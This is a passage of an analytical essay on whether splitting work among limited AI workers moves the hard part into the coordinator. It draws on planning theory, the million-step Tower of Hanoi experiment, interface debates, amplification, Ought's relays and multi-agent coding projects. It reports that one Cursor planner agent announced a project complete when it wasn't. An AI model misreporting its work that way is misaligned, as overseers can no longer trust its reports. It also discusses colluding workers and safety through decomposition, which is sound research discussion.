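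Their main results also assume that the program can fill each gap separately. If r gaps interact, it has to solve them together, which takes b^(rk) tries, where b is the number of options per step and k is the number of steps per gap. In the twelve-decision problem, two coupled gaps would take 10⁶ tries and four would take 10¹², as many as direct search. This supports the part of the relocation claim that says splitting helps little when tasks are closely coupled, but it doesn't show that the hard part moves into the coordinator, which could assign all the coupled gaps to one worker. The plan would still fail if that worker had to be as powerful as a direct solver.

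### Programs that find their own divisions

These results mostly concern how well a given hierarchy performs, but planning researchers also wrote programs that find hierarchies. In *A Theory of Abstraction for Hierarchical Planning*, Craig Knoblock shows how an algorithm can do this for the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of different-sized disks from one of three pegs to another, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. A useful hierarchy starts with a plan for the largest disk alone and adds the smaller disks one level at a time. Knoblock's algorithm finds, without human help, a reformulation of the puzzle that reduces the search from exponential to linear.

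Checking a division can also take little computation. *The Downward Refinement Property* (Bacchus and Yang, 1991) gives conditions that guarantee the property for one family of hierarchies, and a program can check them in polynomial time, meaning that the time grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. Bacchus and Yang's later program, Highpoint, takes a hierarchy from Knoblock's system Alpine and improves it with information from trial runs. None of these programs was close to a powerful general optimizer, so a fairly simple coordinator can sometimes find a good division by itself.

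The examples come from planning problems with a complete list of actions and their exact effects. A program can use such a list to determine which details it may safely ignore. Nobody has a list like that for a nanofactory, and working out which effects matter would be a large part of the project. Even with such a list, Knoblock says the conditions for the full savings would be difficult to guarantee in general, so his algorithm uses a rule of thumb to judge hierarchies.

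Valtorta (2018) describes a case in which finding guidance for a search takes as much work as it saves. A search program can estimate its distance from the goal by solving a simplified problem that leaves out some of the rules, but it may have to search the simplified problem too, perhaps using an even simpler one. If the program has to find the best possible solution, this extra searching does not reduce its total work unless it has another shortcut through the simplified problems. The restriction to best solutions matters because any working design would be enough for a nanofactory project.

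### Choosing among known recipes

Combining recipes for splitting tasks can still be very hard, even if engineers have already written them for each kind of task and the coordinator might not have to invent any divisions. *Complexity Results for HTN Planning* (Erol, Hendler and Nau, 1994) studies planning with hierarchical task networks, in which a program receives large tasks and recipes, called methods, that break them into smaller ones. A trip to New York might break down into booking a flight, getting to the airport and boarding the plane, or into renting a car and driving. The program keeps applying recipes until only basic actions remain, and it must put those actions in an order that satisfies all the constraints.

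Erol and colleagues proved that no program can correctly decide, for every such problem, whether a working plan exists. This holds even if each recipe produces at most two smaller tasks and puts them in a fixed order. The difficulty comes from letting the steps of different tasks interleave. Their proof turns two grammars into recipes and lets their steps alternate, so that a plan exists only if both grammars can produce the same string of symbols. Mathematicians already knew that no program can decide, for every pair of grammars, whether such a string exists.

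Restrictions on the recipes make the problem easier. If each recipe breaks a task only into tasks at a lower level, the process has to end, and a program can always find out whether a plan exists. Erol and colleagues give the example of manufacturing, where components are built first and then joined, which is probably also how a nanofactory project would proceed. A program can also find out whether a plan exists if all the tasks must be done one after another, although the time it needs may grow extremely fast. Erol and colleagues conclude that the hardest part of this kind of planning is handling interactions among tasks that still have to be broken down.

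Part of the difficulty also comes from the rule in Erol and colleagues' formalism that a plan counts only if the recipes produce it. For example, someone whose recipe for driving requires a licence can't add a step to get one. *On the Decidability of HTN Planning with Task Insertion* reports that the general problem becomes decidable once the program may add steps of its own. A coordinator could benefit from similar freedom to ask for an extra part or experiment that no recipe mentions.

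These theorems show that having all the recipes is not enough when the tasks interact freely. They don't prove that a coordinator must be superintelligent, because they concern the worst cases, and even a superintelligence could not solve an undecidable problem. They also treat the recipes as given, so they don't measure how hard it is to invent a good one.

### A million steps without an error

*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) used the Tower of Hanoi to test whether many small calls to an unreliable language model could complete a very long task perfectly. With 20 disks, the shortest solution takes 2²⁰ − 1 moves, or 1,048,575. In an earlier test cited in the paper, leading models could usually solve the puzzle with five or six disks, but their success rate soon fell to zero with more.

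Meyerson and colleagues gave each move to a separate call, so each call is a worker in the sense used here. Each worker received the rules, the previous move, the current position of the disks and a strategy, and had to return the next move and the resulting position. An ordinary program coordinated the workers by passing each resulting position to the next one and counting votes.

For each move, the program collected answers until one of them was k votes ahead of every other. If an answer has a probability p of being right, and there is only one wrong answer competing with it, the right answer wins with probability

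1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)ᵏ)

Suppose a worker makes one mistake in a thousand moves. Without voting, the chance of completing the whole puzzle without a mistake is less than one in 10⁴⁵⁰. If the winning move must lead by three votes, the chance of a wrong decision on each move falls to about one in a billion, and the chance of completing the puzzle without a mistake rises to about 99.9 per cent. For a task a thousand times longer, a lead of four votes would give about the same chance of success. The calculation assumes that mistakes are independent. Voting helps much less if workers tend to make the same mistake on the same move.

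To make shared mistakes less likely, the program threw away any answer that was in the wrong format or longer than 750 tokens (the short chunks of text that language models process). Confused workers tended to write long answers. In one sample, a worker misread the position, found three legal moves where there should have been one, and kept repeating the same reasoning until it reached its output limit.

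According to Meyerson and colleagues' analysis, the expected cost grows exponentially with the number of moves assigned to each worker, because workers' votes count together only if their whole series of moves match. With one move per worker, the cost grows only slightly faster than the length of the task.

They compared several models on a sample of moves before choosing one for the full run. Small models without special training in long reasoning had error rates similar to those of more advanced ones. OpenAI's o3-mini made the fewest mistakes, but they chose another OpenAI model, gpt-4.1-mini, because it had by far the lowest projected cost among the proprietary models. In two trial runs on the same 10,000 moves, gpt-4.1-mini never got the same move wrong both times.

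With a required lead of three votes, the system completed all 1,048,575 moves without an error. Voting settled most moves quickly, but one took eighteen rounds. In the sample wrong answers for that move, the worker read a list of disks from the wrong end and mistook the bottom disk for the top one. The right answer still won, but if this kind of mistake had been more common, it could have ruined the run, because one bad move spoils everything after it.

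### Who supplied the division

Meyerson and colleagues, rather than the workers, chose the subtasks. They decided in advance that each would be one move, and they describe finding good divisions automatically as a separate open problem. In the main experiment, they also put the strategy into every prompt. The worker was to move the smallest disk one peg clockwise if the previous move hadn't involved it, and otherwise to make the only legal move with another disk. Models usually suggested this strategy themselves when they weren't given one.

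In the twelve-decision problem, even a worker who knows the milestones has a thousand sequences to try. In the puzzle, the strategy determined every move, so a worker only had to apply a two-line rule correctly. Meyerson and colleagues call this execution, as opposed to insight, and chose the puzzle to test execution alone. They acknowledge that a short conventional program could solve it.

In this experiment, a simple coordinator got a small model to produce a very long result without errors, which is useful evidence that a long task does not by itself require a powerful model. It also answers the practical worry that small mistakes in divided work would pile up until the result was useless. But the relocation claim is about finding the division, which people had already done before the experiment began.

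The voting method might also be hard to use in design work. It counts two answers as the same only if they match exactly, which works when there is one correct move, but two good lens designers would almost never produce identical lenses. Meyerson and colleagues suggest using a language model to recognise equivalent answers, but that would give the coordinator some of the judgement that a plain vote count avoids. They also argue that small subtasks could make AI safer, because each worker sees little of the whole and would find it harder to collude with others. They didn't test this, and small subtasks would not help much if choosing them required a dangerous system.

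In a smaller experiment on multiplication, Meyerson and colleagues did let the workers choose the division. Some calls to gpt-4.1-mini proposed ways to split a problem into two simpler ones and a rule for combining the answers. Other calls voted on the proposals. The system split each simpler problem in the same way, down to a fixed depth, then solved the smallest pieces and combined the results. As it used more votes, its success rate rose to 100 per cent for multiplying two five-digit numbers and 95 per cent for two six-digit numbers, well above the rate for a single call.

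So a small model can choose a workable division, at least when the task is familiar. Long multiplication is in many textbooks, so the model had probably seen many worked examples in training and had few candidate divisions to consider. A harder test would use a task that nobody has yet divided successfully, with couplings that the coordinator has to discover. Some developers now train models specifically to hand out subtasks, though this training is also easiest where there are many solved examples.

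## Defining interfaces and combining the results

Even with a good list of subtasks, the coordinator has to make the finished parts fit together. In the Tower of Hanoi experiment this took almost no effort, because each worker needed little more than the disk positions from the previous one. But in most design work, the coordinator has to decide in advance what each worker should know about the other parts, and someone has to notice what the specifications left out when the parts come back. The capability premise is harder to dismiss for this work than for any other part of the coordinator's job.

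### Why good interfaces are scarce

John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, makes the general argument in *Interfaces as a Scarce Resource*. He begins with the design writer Don Norman's refrigerator, which had one control labelled for the freezer and one for the fresh food, but only one thermostat and one cooling unit. One control set the thermostat, and the other divided the cold air between the compartments.

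Suppose the unit produces ten units of cooling and sends 60% to the freezer, so the freezer gets six and the food gets four. An owner who wants eight for the freezer and four for the food has to raise the total to twelve and the freezer's share to two-thirds. If he only turns the thermostat up to twelve, the freezer gets 7.2 and the food gets 4.8, which may be enough to freeze lettuce.

Wentworth uses "interface" for any method of translating between how a thing works and what people want from it. That covers more than how parts fit together, but a good specification also translates in this way. For example, "pixels no larger than five micrometres" turns what the microscope's buyer wants into a requirement the sensor designer can use.

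Some translations are easy. Two short formulas would fix the refrigerator, and a buyer of petrol only has to name the type, amount, place and time, because existing standards settle the rest. Contract law is so complicated that even a summary of its key points would fill a book. People pay a lot for interfaces to complicated systems, and Wentworth infers from this that such interfaces are scarce. Tax accountants, contract lawyers and programmers earn their living largely by translating. Wentworth once listened to a designer and an engineer argue for half an hour about moving one item to the top of a web page. They disagreed about whether everything else had to move, because the designer's tools built pages from the bottom up and the engineer's from the top down.

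In August 2022 he used this to argue against dividing up alignment research, in what he called an uncharitable rant. In his experience, people are bad at finding good ways to divide problems that nobody has divided before, and anyone who could do it reliably would make a lot of money. He agreed that production lines and competitive markets divide work well, and he was more hopeful about mathematics than about anything that touches the real world. But he thought that a single subproblem people can't divide, at any level, could ruin a plan that relies on dividing work.

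If a project has a thousand subproblems, and each independently has a 99% chance of being divisible, the chance that all of them are divisible is about one in 23,000. But an indivisible subproblem stops the project only if it is too big for one worker. The microscope's lead engineer never divided the lens, because one designer could handle it. Wentworth was mostly thinking of people with a few minutes each, for whom almost any real problem is too big. A worker that can concentrate for a week would meet far fewer such problems.

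Coordination can also be scarce without being superhumanly difficult. The lawyers and project managers in Wentworth's examples are ordinary professionals. Their fees are a reason to expect coordination to be slow and expensive, but the capability premise holds only if people like them could not find the necessary interfaces at all, or not in time.

### Trade-offs that cross a boundary

Steven Byrnes, who worked on teams inventing new devices before he turned to alignment research, gave a reason why some interfaces might be that hard. In a comment on Yudkowsky's "AGI Ruin", he imagined an AI system that designs a better microscope and hands a geometry problem to one of its workers. If the worker knew only the geometry problem, Byrnes would expect the system to get stuck, because he doubts that the tasks people care about split cleanly. If the worker also knew about the microscope and chose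 its actions partly to improve it, he wasn't sure that this would count as dividing the task, or how it would make anything safer.

His evidence came from his last job. He often sketched algorithms, read specification sheets for lasers and programmable chips, and worked out what the users needed, although he wasn't the best person on the team at any of these. He did this because the best solution to a laser problem was sometimes a different algorithm, and the best solution to a chip problem was sometimes to realise that the users' requirements weren't quite what the team had thought. A team of ten could manage this by constantly explaining things to each other until their knowledge overlapped heavily. He was sure that a hundred people with a tenth of the time each would fail.

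Byrnes's two cases leave out a worker who reports trade-offs to the coordinator without pursuing the overall goal. Suppose an instrument needs a laser and a processor, and a cleverer algorithm can work with a weaker laser but needs a more expensive processor. The coordinator asks both workers for a menu of prices:

| Laser power | Cost of the laser | Cost of a processor that can work with it |
|---|---|---|
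| 1 watt | $5,000 | $100 |
| 0.5 watts | $1,500 | $400 |
| 0.25 watts | $600 | $3,000 |

She adds up each row and finds that the pair costs only $1,900 at half a watt. It would have cost $5,100 if she had fixed the power at one watt in advance. She has solved a laser problem by changing the algorithm, although she may know very little about lasers or algorithms. Neither worker needs to know what the instrument is for.

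The menu is short because only one quantity crosses the boundary between the two jobs. With six quantities at ten levels each, a complete menu would have a million rows. Somebody also has to know which quantities to include. Nobody working on the microscope would have listed heat before the picture blurred. A mistake about what the users need won't appear on any worker's menu either. In cases like these, Byrnes is probably right that someone has to understand several parts at once. His own career suggests that a moderately good understanding of each can be enough, at least for the kinds of devices he worked on.

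He also gave an example of a task with no obvious division, Claude Shannon's invention in 1948 of information entropy, a measure of how much information a message carries. It is hard to see how a coordinator could have split that task, since describing the subtasks would have required the concept Shannon had yet to invent. Byrnes thinks an AI that invents concepts has to learn by trial and error which of its own thoughts are worth having, and he considers such systems dangerous by default.

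### Amplification and the 2018 objection

People had argued about this for years before Byrnes and Wentworth wrote. Much of the argument concerned a proposal by Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher. According to *Paul's research agenda FAQ*, which Christiano endorsed as a reasonable account of his views, he wanted people to be able to build arbitrarily powerful AI assistants that could compete with less safe alternatives and would try only to help their operators.

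*Problems with Amplification/Distillation* summarises the method. It starts with a person, H, and a simple AI agent, A[0]. In the amplification step, H works with many copies of A[0], which together form a larger and more capable system. In the distillation step, developers make a faster, automated version of that system, called A[1]. Then they repeat both steps with the new agent:

A[n+1] = Distil(Amplify(H, A[n]))

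Anyone who receives a question can split it and pass on the pieces, so coordination is spread over a tree of people and agents, with no one coordinating the whole. If the method works, a group can become very capable even if none of its members was a powerful optimizer at the start.

Yudkowsky published a long objection in 2018. He had earlier pressed Christiano to describe such a group, and Christiano described people who each work for a single day, pass messages to one another and don't know the overall plan. Yudkowsky asked how they could invent Hessian-free optimization, a way of training neural networks that uses second derivatives, if each of them started the day knowing only arithmetic and had just about learned algebra by the evening. He chose this technique because he knew of no everyday metaphor that would let someone use it in a design without understanding calculus.

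He could see them succeeding only as clerks who run a computer program by hand, each following rules without any of them understanding the whole program. The clerks might all be good people, but they couldn't apply their judgement to a plan they didn't understand. The program on their sheets of paper would then be the powerful optimizer. This objection goes further than the relocation claim because the dangerous search could arise in their combined work even if every worker and coordinator were limited and well-meaning.

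Christiano agreed that well-meaning agents could carry out a harmful optimization, and he never claimed that safe parts guarantee a safe system. He wanted to combine weak agents into a more capable group without creating that kind of optimization. He also thought that people who each had only a short time would eventually converge on good enough answers. He saw the real disagreement as being about how far mental work can be divided, and he hoped to settle it by experiment.

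In comments on the FAQ, Yudkowsky applied the same objection to checking a system's reasoning. Christiano hoped that people could inspect each small step. Yudkowsky answered that anyone who could recognise steps that add up to intelligence and safety would already know enough to build a safe AI directly. He distrusts elaborate routes to things that nobody knows how to do directly, and compared them to a scheme in which voters elect representatives slightly wiser than themselves, who elect others slightly wiser again, and so on up to the government. He doubted that this scheme would get rid of corrupt politicians.

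This claim is too strong as a general rule. No single engineer knows how to design an airliner, yet companies design them. But aircraft companies had decades to work out how to divide the job, and their engineers know that they are building an aircraft. The groups that Christiano described would have neither advantage.

### Ought's experiments

Ought, a non-profit research organisation, studied whether people can answer difficult questions by breaking the thinking into small pieces for individuals who "don't know the big picture" (*Progress update*, July 2018). Its best-known test was a relay run in a web app. Ought's *Progress update* (December 2018) explains that the app was for exploring how people divide problems without having to use a tree of questions and answers.

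*Solving Math Problems by Relay* (Goldhaber and Evans, 2020) describes how 103 volunteer programmers worked on problems from Project Euler, a website of mathematical puzzles that people solve by writing code, between September and November 2018. One player worked for ten minutes, then passed the code and a document of notes to another player, who had not seen the problem before. The chain ended when someone computed the right answer, which the website could verify. A single player would have needed 20 to 90 minutes for each problem.

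The players started forty problems and solved four. On one of the four, "Prize Strings", they quickly built on each other's work. On one unsolved problem, they came within a hundred-millionth of the right answer. The longest chain had 41 players, who made a lot of progress but failed, probably because of a mistake in one line of code. It stayed there to the end because the problem was so large and complex that players had trouble finding the mistake in ten minutes.

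A player later commented that there were sometimes ten pages of notes with no clear next step, and reading them used up the whole turn. The player did best when someone had left a self-contained job. In a problem about prime numbers, for instance, an earlier player had worked out that the group needed a fast test for whether a number is prime. Writing one took about ten minutes and required no understanding of the rest of the problem. The earlier player had found a good interface, which the next player could use without knowing how it was found.

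Wentworth treated the relay as strong evidence for his view. A participant had told him that the notes were mostly useless and that one person, usually the same one, would eventually ignore them and solve the whole problem in a single turn. Goldhaber and Evans concluded only that relays with inexperienced players were probably less efficient than people working alone. They hadn't made a rigorous comparison, and players might have improved with practice.

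The poor result is also less surprising given how little time the players had. They worked for 48 hours in all, or 288 turns, which is about seven turns and 72 minutes per problem. One person working without handovers would have needed roughly that long. Before anyone played, Shah predicted that one of the harder problems might take a relay more than fifty times as long as it would take him, which by his estimate was over 250 hours, or 1,500 turns. If he was even roughly right, the experiment was far too short to show whether a relay could solve such problems, though taking fifty times as long would itself be a serious drawback.

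In 2019 Ought ran experiments with another app, Mosaic, in which people divided a task into a tree and each saw only one piece. It also switched from dividing up tasks to dividing up the evaluation of experts' work, with more than sixty participants who together worked over 150 hours a week. In an experiment reported in January 2020, participants judged short, structured arguments for claims about film reviews. Each participant saw one step of an argument, without the review or the other steps. Participants could still tell some valid arguments from invalid ones, because arguments for false claims sometimes contained a step that looked implausible on its own.

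That is encouraging for anyone who wants to check divided work piece by piece, though a claim about a film review is much simpler than a machine. Such a check also catches only errors visible within one step, and every part of the microscope would have passed it.

EleutherAI's *Factored Cognition* tested the same idea with GPT-3 on nested arithmetic, where the model has to work out an inner expression before it can use the result in an outer one. With one level of nesting, the model was right 66% of the time when it worked in steps and 15% when it answered directly. With three levels, the figures were 17% and under 2%. Dividing the problem helped at every depth, but one wrong step was enough to make the answer wrong. Voting on each step, as in the later Tower of Hanoi experiment, deals with this problem when mistakes are random, but it can't supply a line that is missing from every specification.

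Ought decided not to continue the relay. It also tried using language models to divide questions automatically, and reached 30% accuracy on a set of complex questions about facts on the web. By August 2022, according to Wentworth, Ought was still trying to make divided work succeed with better interfaces and some machine learning, while Christiano had moved on to more basic research.

### Copies of one model

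Many commenters who replied to Wentworth accept that human organisations divide work badly, but deny that copies of an AI would have the same problems. Shah pointed out that people in a bureaucracy often don't share its goals, whereas he hoped an AI trained for the purpose would just try to do its task. Wei Dai added that economists attribute most of the inefficiency of firms and markets to people wanting different things, so most of it should disappear if everyone wanted the same thing.

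Wentworth replied that he had worked at startups of about twenty people who mostly did want the same thing, and they still had plenty of trouble coordinating. In his view the main difficulty is finding out who needs what and which piece of work caused a success or a failure (prices can carry some of this information even among people who share a goal). He also described how a tree of well-meaning people could go wrong. Someone far down ignores the question and writes that the person at the top urgently needs to know something else. If the message is persuasive, each person who reads it passes it up. A large enough tree will produce many such messages, and the most persuasive one will reach the top, whether or not it is true. This selection would be a search that nobody designed and no worker or coordinator controls.

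Shah's best reply is that developers could train one model in a procedure for working together and then copy it a thousand times. Training a thousand employees for a week takes a thousand weeks of work, so copies could use far more elaborate procedures than people. Shah suspected that the relay players would have done significantly better if they had agreed on a procedure beforehand. Wentworth accepted that copies have this advantage, but said that if so much depends on it, proposals should make it central and someone should test it on people first. But copies of one model tend to share blind spots, so a thousand of them might all fail to account for heat.

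Shah also said that if each agent can ask two subquestions, a hundred rounds of amplification approximate a group of 2¹⁰⁰ agents, which could use strategies that no human organisation can. Wentworth replied that bureaucracies seem to get worse as they grow. This trend might reverse at some enormous size, but he saw no particular reason to expect that.

Another commenter defended big companies, arguing that groups regularly achieve things no individual can. Wentworth said this missed the point, because a group of a hundred can succeed while a few members do most of the hard thinking. The question for dividing work is whether the group can succeed when every member does only a small piece.

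The exchange most relevant to the claim that splitting a task moves the hard part into the coordinator began with a suggestion that 90 or even 99% of the work in such a system could go into designing incentives, watching for errors and training the participants. Most human projects couldn't devote that much of their effort to coordination, but a system of copies might. Wentworth answered that the system would still have to do all this work itself, and that designing it seemed about as hard as solving alignment, if not harder. His answer comes very close to the claim. However, he gave no detailed argument for the comparison, and it concerns organising alignment research, where it is hard to tell a good answer from a bad one, whereas an engineer can at least try to measure whether two parts fit.

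### When a few interfaces are enough

How much a coordinator has to know depends on how strongly the parts affect each other. Herbert Simon's 1962 essay "The Architecture of Complexity" describes the favourable case, which he called a nearly decomposable system. Each part of such a system behaves almost independently of the others in the short run, and depends on them in the long run only through some total or average.

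His example was a building whose rooms have well-insulated walls and are divided into cubicles by thin partitions. The cubicles in one room soon reach nearly the same temperature, while differences between rooms last much longer. To predict how one room will slowly warm the next, an engineer needs only its average temperature, so a single number is enough for the interface between two rooms, however complicated they are inside.

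A simple model shows how weak the remaining couplings must be. Suppose each designer chooses one setting, x. A part on its own brings a benefit of 2x − x², so its best setting is 1. But each part is also coupled to m others, and every coupled pair reduces the total benefit by 2ε times the product of their two settings. Taking these couplings into account, the best setting for every part is 1/(1 + mε). If the designers ignore each other and all choose 1, they lose a fraction

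(mε)²

of the benefit they could have had.

With ε at 0.1 and two neighbours for each part, the loss is 4% whether the machine has ten parts or a million. If each part is coupled to ten others at the same strength, the whole benefit disappears. In a machine with a thousand parts where every part affects every other, a coupling of only 0.001 would eliminate 99.8% of the benefit. Even when the couplings are weak, their sum at each part has to be small, or the coordinator has to account for them in the interface. In this model she could do that with one number, by telling everyone to use 1/(1 + mε). She would need to know m and ε, and if the couplings differed between parts, she would need many more numbers.

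The same idea appears as advice to managers in *How to partition teams to move fast?*, where one participant recommended dividing work along "low-dimensional interfaces", meaning boundaries that few quantities cross. An opponent objected that teams divided this way would miss solutions that cross the boundaries. The reply was that each team gains more freedom inside its own boundary and can find better solutions there. Both points can be true of the same project. Byrnes's laser problem needed a solution that crossed the boundary, and the lens designer also needed freedom to try unusual shapes of glass.

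The participant also quoted advice to programmers not to divide a new project too early, because good boundaries tend to emerge later. A coordinator's early specification is therefore partly a guess. She may have to let one worker or a small group explore several parts together before she knows where the boundaries should be.

Simon thought that most complex systems in nature and society are nearly decomposable, but he also suspected that people might fail to notice or understand any that aren't. We therefore can't infer from his examples how common tightly coupled machines would be among all possible machines. But a coordinator, unlike someone studying nature, can look for a design that is easy to divide and accept that it will be larger or slower. The microscope's lead engineer could have left a gap between the sensor and the arm, or specified a sensor that runs much cooler than she thought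 necessary.

Margins like these work when the design has performance to spare. Nobody knows how much a nanofactory would have. If almost everything affects everything else in every design that works, extra margins won't help and the coordinator will need a detailed understanding of the whole machine. If clumsier designs also work, she may need to understand only the quantities that cross a few boundaries.

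### Finding an interface once

A good interface can be very hard to find and very easy to use. Shannon's entropy, which Byrnes chose as an example of work that can't be divided, has since made other work much easier to divide. For a source that produces symbols with probabilities pᵢ, the entropy in bits per symbol is

H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

If four symbols have probabilities of a half, a quarter, an eighth and an eighth, the entropy H is 1.75 bits per symbol. One engineer can compress the messages by giving the symbols codes of one, two, three and three binary digits, which average 1.75 digits per symbol. Another can design a transmitter that reliably sends at least that many bits per symbol. Shannon proved that, for one sender and one receiver with long enough messages, designing the two separately can work as well as designing them together. The engineers have to agree on little more than a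 number of bits per second.

Finding this boundary took someone of Shannon's ability, but a project manager can rely on it today without having that ability. The same is true of the screw thread on the microscope and, on a much smaller scale, of the relay player's primality test. To that extent, Wentworth's scarcity argument supports the need for occasional excellent inventors more than the need for a powerful coordinator. The inventor doesn't have to run the project, and may have made the invention long before the project began.

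The relevant quantity for a nanofactory is therefore the number of different interfaces still to be found, which could be much smaller than the number of parts. A factory with a million identical arms needs only one specification for how an arm meets its neighbours. Some other interfaces might come from chemistry or existing machine design, although an old interface can fail in a new setting. For example, Shannon's separation of compression from transmission can lose performance when several senders share a channel.

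If only a few interfaces are missing, people might find them slowly, using AI workers for calculations and experiments. If hundreds are missing, and each takes an insight like Shannon's, people would be unlikely to find them all in the three months to two years that Yudkowsky expects to have. A developer would then want an AI that invents interfaces much faster than people do, and that AI would need a broad understanding of the parts on both sides of each boundary. This is the most convincing case for the capability premise, and it would apply even if the developer called the AI a worker and somebody else the coordinator.

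## Coordinating by repeated adjustment and testing

One of the main replies to the relocation claim is that the coordinator may not have to invent hundreds of interfaces in advance, a task that might require great ability. It could start with a rough division, look at what the workers produce and change whatever doesn't work. If this reply is right, a simple rule for making changes can replace a deep understanding of the machine, because the workers and the tests supply the information. Mathematicians have proved that such a rule works for one class of problems.

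### Setting a price

Suppose two workers share four units of a resource, such as electrical power for two parts of a machine. The first gets a benefit of 8x − x² from x units, and the second gets 4y − y² from y units. The coordinator knows neither formula. It announces a price per unit, and each worker requests the amount that maximizes its benefit minus the total price of that amount. If the requests total more than four units, the coordinator raises the price by half the excess and asks again.

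At a price of p, the first worker asks for 4 − p/2 units and the second for 2 − p/2.

| Price | First worker asks for | Second worker asks for | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 2 | 6 |
| 1 | 3.5 | 1.5 | 5 |
| 1.5 | 3.25 | 1.25 | 4.5 |
| 1.75 | 3.125 | 1.125 | 4.25 |

The price approaches 2, and its distance from 2 halves every round, falling to about 0.002 after ten rounds. At a price of 2, the first worker takes three units and the second takes one, for a total benefit of 18, compared with 16 for an equal split. No division gives more than 18, because each worker buys until one more unit is worth no more to it than the price, and both pay the same price, so moving a little of the resource from one to the other would gain nothing.

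This method is called dual decomposition. *Notes on Decomposition Methods* (Boyd, Xiao and colleagues, 2008) compares it to what economists call tatonnement, in which prices move until supply equals demand. *Convergence Analysis of Dual Decomposition Algorithm in Distributed Optimization* (2021) describes a version in which the coordinator only updates the prices, and workers who can talk to their neighbours can do even that without it. Using prices also avoids the long menus that made trade-offs between the laser and the processor hard to scale. For six shared quantities, the coordinator announces only six prices per round and each worker replies with six amounts.

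The coordinator must avoid changing the price too much at each step. If it changed the price by twice the excess, the price would alternate between 0 and 4 forever. It must also treat the early replies only as requests, because at a price of zero the workers ask for six units and only four are available. Boyd's *Decomposition Methods* describes an alternative that never exceeds the limit, in which the coordinator assigns each worker an amount and asks what a little more would be worth. Starting from two units each, the first worker would report a value of 4 per unit and the second a value of 0, so the coordinator would shift some of the resource to the first.

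The proof requires concave benefits, meaning that each extra unit adds no more than the one before. It also requires simple coupling, meaning that the workers affect each other only through something like a shared total. Even then, the price may settle while the requests keep changing. If every unit were worth exactly 2 to both workers, at a price of 2 each would do equally well with any amount, so the coordinator would have to divide the units itself.

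Without concavity, there may be no right price. Suppose each of two workers needs three units to do anything, and then earns 10. Below a price of about 3.33, both ask for three units, which is too many, and above it neither asks for any. The coordinator has to pick one of the workers. This problem is nonconvex, and *Decomposition and Successive Decomposition Methods and Algorithms for Nonconvex Optimization* (2026) concludes that the standard price method does not apply to such problems and proposes a modified one. Engineering design has many thresholds like this, such as whether a motor fits in its housing, so the theorem covers only part of what a coordinator does.

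### Two parts that must change together

Adjustment can also stall when parts have to match. Suppose two workers each design one part of a machine. The machine earns 2 if both parts use standard A, 3 if both use standard B, and nothing if they differ. Both parts currently use A. If either worker switches to B alone, earnings fall from 2 to nothing, so a coordinator that keeps only the changes that help will never leave A. To reach B, someone has to try changing both parts at once.

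The problem comes from changing one part at a time and keeping whatever scores better, as much testing does, and not from the use of prices. If each worker could say what each standard would be worth to it, assuming the other worker matched, the coordinator could add up the answers and choose B.

With two parts, trying a change to both at once takes no intelligence. But a machine with a thousand parts has 499,500 pairs and about 166 million groups of three, and a coordinator that doesn't know which parts belong together may have to try a large share of them. At one test per second, the pairs would take about six days and the groups of three more than five years. A coordinator that understood the machine could skip most of these tests. How much it needs to understand therefore depends on how many parts have to change together and how fast it can test each change. Software is a favourable case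 because tests are quick and programmers can undo a failed change. In 2026, two teams described what happened when they had many AI agents work on one program.

### Sixteen agents without a planner

In *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*, Nicholas Carlini reports an experiment at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. He set sixteen copies of Claude Opus 4.6 to write a C compiler, a program that translates C code into instructions for a processor. They had to write it from scratch and make it good enough to compile Linux.

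No agent planned the project or gave orders. Each worked on its own copy of the code and usually picked whatever problem looked most obvious next. To claim a task, an agent put a text file with the task's name in a shared folder. If two agents claimed the same task, Git, the program that tracked their changes, forced the second to choose another. When an agent finished, it merged the others' changes into its own copy, sent back the result and deleted the text file. The changes often conflicted, but the agents could usually resolve the conflicts themselves.

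At first the work was easy to divide, because the compiler failed hundreds of separate tests and each agent could take a different one. Once the compiler passed 99% of them, each agent tried to compile a different small program. They got stuck when they reached the Linux kernel, because compiling it was a single large test. Every agent hit the same bug, fixed it and overwrote the other agents' fixes, so sixteen agents made no more progress than one would have.

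Carlini's solution was to use GCC, an established, working compiler. A new test program compiled most of the kernel's files with GCC and a random selection with Claude's compiler. If the kernel ran, the files in that selection were fine. If it didn't, the agent could hand some of them back to GCC and try again to narrow down the fault. If 20 files out of 2,000 trigger bugs, a random selection of 100 will include one of them on average, usually a different one from those other agents get. The agent can then find it by halving the selection about seven times.

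That left bugs that appeared only when two particular files were both compiled with the new compiler, although each worked without the other. Testing one file at a time can't reveal such a bug, for much the same reason that testing one part at a time can't find standard B. The project also needed delta debugging to find the pairs.

Over two weeks and nearly 2,000 sessions, costing just under $20,000, the agents produced 100,000 lines of code that could build Linux for three processor families. This is good evidence that a large project can make substantial progress without a central planner. But Carlini did part of the coordinator's job himself. He spent most of his effort on the agents' working environment, including the tests, and when he saw them repeating mistakes, he wrote new tests to catch those mistakes. He also gave some agents special roles, such as merging duplicate code. His idea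 of using GCC to split up the kernel was probably the most important coordinating decision in the project.

The arrangement didn't make up for the workers' limits either. Claude Opus 4.5, the previous model, had produced a compiler that passed large test suites but could not compile any large real project. With Opus 4.6, new features and bug fixes still often broke existing features, even after Carlini added automatic checks to block such changes. He concluded that the compiler had nearly reached the limits of the model's abilities.

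### Hundreds of agents with planners

Cursor, a company that makes a code editor with built-in AI, also began without a planner but abandoned that approach. Its main test was to build a web browser. Wilson Lin's *Scaling long-running autonomous coding* describes the first attempt, in which agents of equal rank used a shared file to see what the others were doing and to claim tasks. A lock let only one agent change the file at a time. Agents held the lock too long or failed to release it, so twenty agents did only as much work as two or three. Removing the lock reduced the waiting, but the agents still avoided difficult tasks and made small, safe changes, and long periods passed without progress.

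Lin's *Towards self-driving codebases* describes the arrangements that followed. A fixed plan made in advance left everyone waiting for the slowest worker and adapted badly to new problems. Next, a single agent planned, assigned, reviewed and merged all the work, but was overwhelmed. It paused at random, did workers' jobs itself and announced that the project was complete when it wasn't.

In the design that lasted, a root planner is responsible for the whole goal and writes no code. It creates tasks, and it can hand an entire area to a subplanner, which can divide that area further. Workers have no information about the larger project and don't communicate with each other. When a worker finishes, it sends the planner a note covering what it did, where it departed from the task and any concerns, and the planner then decides what to do next. These notes play the same role as the workers' requests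 in the price example, but using them takes far more judgement than adding two numbers.

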